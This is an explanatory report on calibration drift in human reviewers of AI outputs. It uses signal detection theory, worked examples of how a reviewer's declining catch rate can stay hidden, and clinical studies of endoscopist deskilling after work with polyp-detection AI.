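# Calibration drift in human reviewers of AI outputs

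## How a reviewer's standard can drift unnoticed

Calibration drift in a human reviewer is a gradual change in the reviewer's judgments relative to a fixed reference. A reviewer here is anyone who accepts, corrects or rejects an AI system's output, or who makes a judgment with an AI suggestion in view. Examples include a doctor signing off a message that software drafted, a programmer approving an agent's code, and a contractor grading a chatbot's answers. The drift can come from a changed standard (the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging a fault), lower sensitivity (the reviewer has become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones), or less checking. Engineers and statisticians use the term "calibration drift" for instruments and prediction models. The term has no settled use for people, and the relevant research goes by other names, including automation bias, deskilling and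 rater severity.

An organisation that monitors only the finished work, through complaints, reversals, edit rates or average accuracy, can miss a drift in the reviewer's standard. The AI may improve while its reviewer gets worse, so that the finished work looks as good as before.

### Clinicians as the last check

In medicine, much can depend on the reviewer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. Software flags a possible cancer on an X-ray or drafts a reply to a patient, and the clinician, as the "final filter", accepts, rejects or revises the output. AHRQ adds that this requires people to review effectively and consistently, which they sometimes don't do.

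Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. US law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. To make this possible, FDA guidance from January 2026 recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the algorithm and the data behind it, the relevant facts about the patient, and a warning when an expected input is missing. Software for urgent, critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. Software that analyses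 medical images also stays regulated, because it fails an earlier criterion. For exempt software, the clinician's ability to review roughly takes the place of device regulation.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to override an output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by sector-specific law.

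Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the assumption behind all this fragile, and give a hypothetical example in which an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and leaves the doctor liable if the tool is right. The example suggests a plausible cause of drift, because disagreeing with the tool burdens the reviewer immediately, while any burden from agreeing usually comes much later, if ever.

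Critics of the present arrangements mostly ask for better conditions for reviewers. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, contains a similar list and a warning that a clinician can become "a procedural confirmer of machine output". These conditions are surely necessary, but a clinician could have all of them all year and still flag half as many of the same errors in December as in January. Article 14 likewise requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no test of whether they still catch errors.

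### Two meanings of "calibration"

Most writing on people and AI uses "calibrated" for a belief that matches the facts. A reviewer with calibrated confidence is right on 80% of the verdicts she is 80% sure of. Two related uses of the word concern the AI rather than the reviewer's own verdicts. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's actual reliability, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls a worker calibrated who knows the AI's true error rate.

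The other meaning comes from instruments. A kitchen scale is calibrated if it reads 1,000 grams with a one-kilogram reference weight on it, and it has drifted if it reads 990 a year later. For a reviewer, the equivalent of the reference weight is a set of outputs with reference answers, which are verdicts established independently of the reviewer. A reviewer who flagged 80 of 100 known faults last spring and now flags only 56 of 100 equally difficult ones has drifted, regardless of how confident she feels. In this report, calibration drift always has this second meaning.

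The distinction matters because confidence is easy to ask about. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent and found that their confidence was flat across tasks while their detection of defects varied substantially. Asking them how confident they were would have revealed almost nothing about where they were missing defects. The study compared tasks rather than tracking reviewers over time, so it isn't evidence of drift, but it is evidence that confidence would be a poor gauge of drift if it occurred. Conversely, a tired reviewer may know that he now misses a lot, in which case his confidence is calibrated but his standard or sensitivity is not.

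A fixed reference also separates drift, which is change in the standard that nobody decided on, from deliberate revision. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shankar and colleagues that marking criteria shift as people judge AI outputs, and their remedy is to write down each new ruling as a principle that later markers apply. A team that does this has revised its standard deliberately, perhaps for good reasons.

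A similar problem arises in exam marking, where a marker's severity means their strictness relative to others who see the same material. Peh and colleagues note that severity can drift and needs monitoring. But this measure can miss drift that reviewers of AI share. If everyone in a department uses the same tool and grows lenient at the same pace, each person's severity relative to the rest stays the same, and only an outside reference would reveal the change.

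### Four changes that look alike

Suppose an audit finds that a doctor approved an AI-drafted message with the wrong dose in it. There are at least four explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The doctor may have followed one wrong suggestion, which is automation bias in a single decision. The FDA distinguishes two forms of this bias: errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Neither form implies drift, because a doctor's error rate can stay the same over time. For example, a doctor might follow three of every ten wrong suggestions on the first day and still follow three of every ten a year later.

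To detect the following of wrong suggestions, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording three things for each case: the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Decisions that went from correct to incorrect are then easy to count. The same review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with S-Detect, an AI aid for ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. An average that flat fits two quite different stories. Either the operators ignored the tool, or its good and bad advice cancelled out, and only the paired decisions can separate the two. (Five patients settle very little in any case, and the tool's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.)

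A reviewer's standard can shift while her ability to detect errors stays the same. The doctor still notices that a dose looks odd, but she now lets it pass unless she is sure it is wrong. A forced-choice test can measure her ability separately, because her standard plays no part in it. The examiner shows her two drafts, one faulty and one sound, and asks which is faulty. If she picks correctly as often as she did last year, her ability is unchanged and her standard has shifted. She should also start catching most of the errors she had been missing as soon as she is told to flag anything doubtful.

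A doctor who has lost sensitivity no longer sees anything odd about the dose, and no instruction will change that. One possible cause is deskilling, which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, define as the decline of skills a person once had, typically because the person now practises them less. They distinguish it from upskilling inhibition, where a trainee who always works with AI never acquires the skill. A before-and-after comparison would find no decline in such a trainee. They describe deskilling as gradual, often imperceptible and hard to measure, and they found little systematic evidence of how, when and for whom it happens. The 22 works in their systematic review were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

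Showing that reviewers have become less sensitive to errors requires testing them repeatedly without the AI, on material of constant difficulty. The need for constant difficulty is easy to overlook. If an AI system stops making crude errors but still makes subtle ones, its reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if their ability hasn't changed.

The last possibility is that the doctor barely read the message. AHRQ uses the term automation complacency for the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. The reviewer's skill and standard may both be fine for the outputs they read properly, but they read fewer outputs that way. If logs show that a reviewer never opened a cited source, they didn't check the citation, but opening the source is much weaker evidence that they did. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* tested the code and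 looked over the results without ever trying a case that would have revealed the hidden defect, and a few who did try one misread what they saw. A stronger test is to ask the reviewer to check every item in a batch fully, give them enough time to do it, and see whether the catch rate recovers.

In practice the four overlap. A doctor who reads less gets less practice and so may lose sensitivity. Natali and colleagues found that some of their sources treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treat it as the consequence.

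### Separating the standard from the sensitivity

Signal detection theory quantifies these differences. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain it for tasks in which people watch for rare targets, and Peh and colleagues apply the same formulas to people who check AI drafts. The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. These impressions scatter around a low value for sound outputs and a higher value for faulty ones, and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any output that seems more wrong than a certain cut-off.

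Two rates describe the result. The catch rate $H$ is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags anyway. Let $z$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations (so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1). Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

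The first quantity, $d'$, measures sensitivity as the distance between the centres of the two groups, in standard deviations. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself.) The second, $c$, measures the reviewer's standard as the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the groups. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards letting things pass. Both formulas assume that the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, which is convenient but may not be true of reviewers.

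A reviewer might start with a catch rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, then have a catch rate of 0.56 a year later. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Catch rate $H$ | False-alarm rate $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| The standard moves | 0.56 | 0.024 | 2.12 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity falls | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| The reviewer reads only 70% of outputs | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.63 | 0.66 |

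The last three rows have the same catch rate but can be told apart by their false alarms. Among 900 sound outputs, the reviewer whose standard has moved raises about 22 false alarms, the one who has lost sensitivity raises 90, and the one who skips three outputs in ten raises 63.

A rise in $c$ alone does not prove that the reviewer has become more lenient. In the row where sensitivity falls, $c$ rises from 0.22 to 0.57, although the reviewer flags exactly as many sound outputs as before. This happens because $c$ measures how far the reviewer's standard is from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint has moved towards the sound outputs as the faulty ones have come to look more like them. If $c$ had instead stayed at 0.22 while the catch rate fell to 0.56, false alarms would have risen to about 28%. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe this pattern when they write that a loss of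 sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms together. False alarms fall when the standard moves towards leniency, but not in either of these cases.

If a reviewer approves 30% of outputs without reading them, their measured $d'$ falls and their $c$ rises, even if they judge the other 70% as accurately as before and with the same cut-off. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) makes the same point about people who stop attending during a long watch, whose missing responses look much like a loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter requirement for evidence. Interpreting the two measures therefore requires some record of whether the reviewer checked the outputs, or a batch that the reviewer certainly read.

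Klein and Feltmate's history of vigilance research shows how long it can remain unclear whether people's standards or their sensitivity have changed. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare signals on a display detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention did not. In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to the effect. Broadbent and Gregory found that the standard for reporting a signal had moved, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity had fallen, even under forced choice. More than sixty years later, researchers still dispute how much of the decline is a real loss of sensitivity. The research documents changes over minutes or hours in people who look for rare faults, and much of the change disappears after a rest.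 It cannot establish that drift builds up over months.

One reason for the long dispute is that observers in many of these studies raised hardly any false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that when the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it can hardly fall further, so a shift in the observer's standard looks the same in the data as a loss of sensitivity. Reviewers of AI outputs may often be in this position. If a programmer rejects sound code once in a thousand changes, it would take many thousands of reviews to detect a drop in that rate.

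Small samples also make it hard to tell a moved standard from a loss of sensitivity. In the example above, a reviewer checking 50 sound outputs would be expected to raise about one false alarm if the standard had moved and five if sensitivity had fallen, a difference that is only suggestive. A count of zero false alarms, or a perfect catch rate, makes $z$ infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of flags and one to the number of items before dividing, and they advise estimating sensitivity across several tests.

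Peh and colleagues observe that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, since a person can get a perfect score by flagging everything. Their test puts true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors and gives credit for not flagging the true statements. Similarly, a department that counts the errors its reviewers catch but not their false alarms can push them into flagging far too much and believe that it has cured the drift.

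### How steady results can hide a worse reviewer

An escape is a faulty output that passes review. The number of escapes depends on how many faulty outputs the AI produces and how many the reviewer catches, so it can stay the same while the reviewer's standard drifts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong at first. The reviewer catches 80, and 20 escape. Later the AI improves, and only 45 of 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer catches 25, so 20 escape again, although the share of faulty outputs caught has fallen from 80% to about 56%.

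| Per 1,000 outputs | At first | Later | Later, with an unchanged reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Caught | 80 | 25 | 36 |
| Escapes | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 56% | 80% |

Complaints don't change, because the same number of errors reaches the outside world. Recorded errors fall by 69%, from 80 to 25, but true errors fall by only 55%, so the AI's developers deserve some credit, but less than the corrections suggest. Nobody in the organisation can see the last column. With the old reviewer, the better AI would have cut escapes to 9, so more than half of the present escapes are due to the decline in reviewing.

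A natural next idea is to check whether the reviewer's flags are justified. This can mislead as well. At first the reviewer raises 80 correct flags and, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, 90 wrong ones, so 47% of the flags are right. If the later decline comes from a moved standard, there are 25 correct flags and about 23 wrong ones, and 52% are right. By that measure the reviewer has improved. (If the decline comes from lost sensitivity, the share drops to about 21%, and somebody would probably notice.)

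In each case, the ordinary review records do not contain the total number of wrong outputs, including those the reviewer passed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that a log of accept and reject decisions is not evidence that a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones, because an output that someone examined and approved looks the same in the log as one that someone rubber-stamped. The missing number has to come from outside the review, either from an independent second look at a sample of passed outputs or from known faults inserted among the outputs under review.

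The figures in the table are chosen to make escapes come out exactly equal, and one might suspect that real cases would rarely be so neat. Lijo gives a reason to expect something close to it. In his model a worker checks an AI draft by searching for a defect, and the chance of not having found it yet decays exponentially with time. The worker knows the AI's error rate $q$ and picks the checking time that minimises total expected cost. Let $\kappa$ be the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, $R$ the time it takes to repair one, and $D$ the time it costs someone later if it escapes. As long as $q$ is above the threshold

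$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{D - R},$$

the best checking time is $\kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect is always $q^{\dagger}$, whatever the value of $q$. A better AI makes this worker faster and leaves the finished work exactly as faulty as before.

In Lijo's example, $\kappa = 5$ minutes, $R = 10$ and $D = 600$, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. Under the formula, at an error rate of 10%, the worker checks each draft for 12 minutes and catches 92% of the defects. At 4.5%, the worker checks for 8 minutes and catches 81%, and at 1%, for less than a minute and catches 15%. The catch rate falls sharply while escapes stay level, although the worker has made no mistake. The exact result depends on the assumptions. If the worker stops at the first defect found, escapes fall from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%, so better AI comes with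 slightly more escapes. The escape rate also changes under other assumptions about how detection grows with time.

Over-trust is worse. A worker in the model who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many defects, provided the error rate is high enough that he still checks at all. He saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra defects are counted. Lijo tested the direction of this effect on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo has no data on human reviewers, and neither the model nor the experiment follows anyone over time. For people, it remains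 a prediction that the number of missed defects stays level as the AI improves.

The model also suggests a fair objection to treating drift as a problem. When errors become rare, it may be sensible to check less and to require more evidence before flagging (prevalence, the share of outputs that are faulty, affects the standard in its own right). A hospital might reasonably prefer a doctor who spends the time saved on patients. This argument holds only if the reviewer knows the current error rate and can return to careful checking when it rises. Lijo's worker does so immediately, but a reviewer who has lost the skill cannot, and one who hasn't noticed her standard slipping has no reason to try. If an update to the AI in the example restores the old rate of 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, a reviewer who still catches 56% of them will miss 44, compared with the 20 she once missed.

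## Colonoscopy without AI after months of working with it

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals may get worse at a task after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor removes them. Polyp-detection software (computer-aided detection, or CADe) analyses the camera's picture in real time and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one.

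A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a high rate are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI software raises the rate in most trials. The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials, with 23,861 participants, that found a 20% relative increase.

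The software flags possible polyps during a colonoscopy, but the doctor still has to search for herself because it can miss polyps and cannot flag any in parts of the bowel that the camera never showed. She is not given a finished output to accept or reject. Colonoscopy therefore provides evidence about people's unaided judgment after they have got used to help, but little direct evidence about how well they check an AI's completed work.

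The detection rate is also a rougher measure than the catch rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. If half of all patients have an adenoma and a doctor detects adenomas in 57% of that half, her detection rate is about 28%. The rate would fall to about 22% if she detected adenomas in only 45% of the patients who have them. It would also fall to about 22% if she performed as well as before but the share of patients with an adenoma dropped from 50% to 39%. Most of the argument over the Polish study below is about which of these happened.

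### A fall in unaided detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The records came from four centres that had joined a trial of AI in colonoscopy and introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

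| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |
| After AI arrived, all | 1,382 | 331 | 24.0% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

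If a hospital had switched the software on for every patient and monitored only those procedures, the Polish figures suggest that its detection rate would have fallen from 28.4% to 25.3%, a decline that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). If it had tested the software by turning it off on some days, it would have seen 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and might have concluded that the tool was helping. Neither comparison would have revealed that the doctors' unaided rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%.

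The AI-assisted rate still fell, so this is at most a partial case of good results hiding a decline in the doctor's skill. That rate is also the most puzzling number in the study, because a randomised trial of the same device, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found a relative increase of about 20%. If the Polish doctors had become worse only at working without AI, their rate with it should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, so something seems to have lowered the rate for both kinds of colonoscopy. The cause could still be the doctors, since inspecting the bowel less thoroughly gives the software less to analyse. But it could equally be something about the winter of 2021–22 that had nothing to do with AI.

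### Other explanations for the fall

The trial's calendar determined which patients had AI in the later period, but doctors' exposure to AI was not assigned in a comparable way. All 19 doctors were exposed at about the same time, and the study has no control centre where doctors continued without AI. The effect of exposure therefore can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed that winter.

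Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find less. But the doctors may have seen different patients rather than more of them, because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed places for diagnostic patients from the waiting list. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, also provides some evidence against fatigue. The detection rate without AI was about the same in a doctor's first three procedures of the day (39.4%) as in later ones (40.9%), while the rate with AI fell from 49.9%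 to 39.9%.

Differences between the patient groups are a more serious problem. The later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate, as Budzyń and colleagues note. But it was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and age had a much larger effect than sex in their model. They adjusted for age only as under or over 60, so age differences could remain within those two groups. For more than a third of patients, the records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy. The records also lacked withdrawal times (how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel on the way out), which would have been the most direct evidence of less careful searching.

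The fall also varied between centres. At one, the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Pooling the paper's counts for the other three gives a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. The rate fell at all four centres, which supports a real effect. However, the two that started highest fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by figures closer to the average.

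Advanced adenomas are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope. The doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards. If they did miss more adenomas, those were probably mostly small ones, which are less likely to become cancer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the confidence interval includes changes of about 0.03 in either direction, roughly half the starting figure.

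Even if the fall is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose an ability in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that people who rely on such tools become less motivated and less focused when the tool is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used polyp-detection AI. In the previous section's terms, the doctors would be checking less, not less sensitive, and a reminder might partly reverse that. Either change would lower the detection rate, so the rate alone can't show which one occurred.

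*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the Polish result as a "signal", its grade for findings from a single study or from a design open to confounding. That seems about right. Three of the study's authors, replying to letters in the journal, similarly described their work as hypothesis-generating and said that trials must now determine whether the effect is genuine.

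### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that addresses some of these problems. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked in three phases: without AI, with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies that the doctors performed between November 2021 and June 2025.

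The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas. The Norwegian quality registry uses this measure because it doesn't require waiting for a pathologist.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v. before (95% CI) | Lowest "after" rate within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | about 26% |
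| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | about 23% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) | about 27% |

None of the changes between the first and last phases was statistically significant, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither deskilling nor upskilling. The last column applies the lower end of each interval to the starting rate to show the largest decline still compatible with the data. This is about 4 percentage points for all the doctors together and about 5 for the experienced ones, who are the natural comparison with the Polish study and its 6-point decline.

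The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12) excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps a good deal with the Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89). In a direct comparison of the unadjusted odds ratios, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in thirteen. The Norwegian result is good evidence against a large lasting loss but weak evidence against a modest one.

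The figures for inexperienced doctors are particularly hard to interpret. Their raw rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the odds ratio is almost exactly 1. The two differ because three doctors with fairly low rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, so the raw average gives more weight to colleagues with higher rates. The odds ratio adjusts for who did each procedure but not for differences between patients. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes should make polyps easier to find. These doctors were also still learning. Their last-phase colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after those in the first phase, and ordinary improvement over that time could have offset some deskilling.

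The measure may also have missed the kind of decline that the Polish figures suggest. If the Polish doctors mainly overlooked small adenomas, a count that excludes polyps under 5 mm would show little of that decline.

Another difference is how much the doctors gained from the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software on than before, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it. People who get little from a tool, or ignore it, have little reason to come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, and there is no sign of a loss in their odds ratio afterwards. But that odds ratio is the least precise of the three, because they did only 476 colonoscopies in the last phase.

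Pedersen and colleagues emphasize timing most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect to use AI again soon may search less actively without it, and may recover the habit of searching actively once they stop using it for good. On this view, deskilling is real but temporary. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it. Testing it would require measuring the same doctors repeatedly while they are using AI and in the weeks after they stop.

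If the temporary account is right, it is bad news for most hospitals because, like the Polish ones, they keep the software after installing it, and their doctors only occasionally work without it.

### Three years of mixed use in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors in that situation for much longer, tracking colonoscopies at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms had the software, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched patients on age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

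The researchers divided the doctors into high and low detectors, according to whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before they had the software. They then tracked the unaided procedures with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way with each success and the other way with each failure. A lasting change in performance changes the score's slope. The scores indicated that the high detectors were improving, but showed no significant change among the low detectors. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract, gives overall detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

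*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It adds that the study covers a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. (The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, as there were none in that study.)

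The Japanese study is useful for studying calibration drift mainly because it is long. A steady decline over three years should have shown up in the running scores, and it didn't. A quick drop soon after the software arrived, which is what the Polish study reports, would be easier to miss, because the rate could then hold steady and still meet a fixed target. Pedersen and colleagues also object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons. Without a group of doctors who never used AI, nobody can say whether the high detectors would have improved even more without it.

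Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February, that doctors in the study had found significantly more high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. If so, a department's detection rate could rise while its doctors became worse at finding the polyps that matter most.

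The *Reply to Henry and East* from the Japanese team confirmed the differences: 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% against 0.7% for cancers. It argued that the numbers were small, that the lesions were too large for AI to make much difference (the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across), and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier cause. The rate of advanced neoplasms, the broader category, did not differ significantly (4.7% without AI, 4.1% with it).

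The counts in the reply make the letter's case look even weaker. In groups of equal size, doctors found almost the same number of high-grade adenomas without AI (79) as with it (72). The percentages fit those counts only if they are shares of the lesions found rather than of the patients. Doctors with AI find many more small adenomas, so the serious ones make up a smaller share of their total even if they miss none. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, since doctors found 31 without AI and 16 with it. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, but it is also hard to believe that the boxes AI draws on the screen made experienced doctors overlook 15 tumours about two centimetres across.

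But if hidden differences between the patients could nearly double the number of cancers in one group, as the team argues in its defence, the matching did not make the groups as alike as intended. The reassuring result is less affected by this problem because it rests on trends among patients examined without AI rather than on a comparison of the two groups, but it depends on the patients in the rooms without AI staying similar for three years. In its reply, the team recommends caution and says that only large, long-term studies can settle the effect on patients.

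Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill that others risk losing. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but the study had only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, names unaided performance after training with AI as the priority for future research.

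Together, the three main studies make a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible, as is a lapse in habits that lasts as long as doctors regularly use the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, which could settle the question, but some of the best opportunities for comparison are disappearing. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA), for instance, recently ran a large randomised comparison between hospitals with and without the software, then decided to buy it for all of them.

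### Whether unaided skill matters if the AI is always on

That purchase raises a more basic question. If every colonoscopy will have AI, perhaps nobody should care what doctors can do without it.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, made the case by analogy. He used to worry that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen, so the need for the old skill had declined along with the skill itself.

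The VA results support this view up to a point. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that 42 facilities received the software and 97 served as controls. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they didn't. The controls matter because Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI when using it has already deskilled the doctors in the unaided group. The VA's control facilities had not received the software, and the benefit still appeared. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, compares the software to a car's reversing camera. Drivers may come to depend on it and have more accidents without it, but it may also prevent accidents.

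van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and on judging which lesions matter. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

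The usual reply is that the AI may not always be available. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, warns in the same Science Media Centre collection that cyber-attacks or failed IT systems could suddenly leave doctors without its support. At the meeting Tanner reports on, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) system for a decade or more and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

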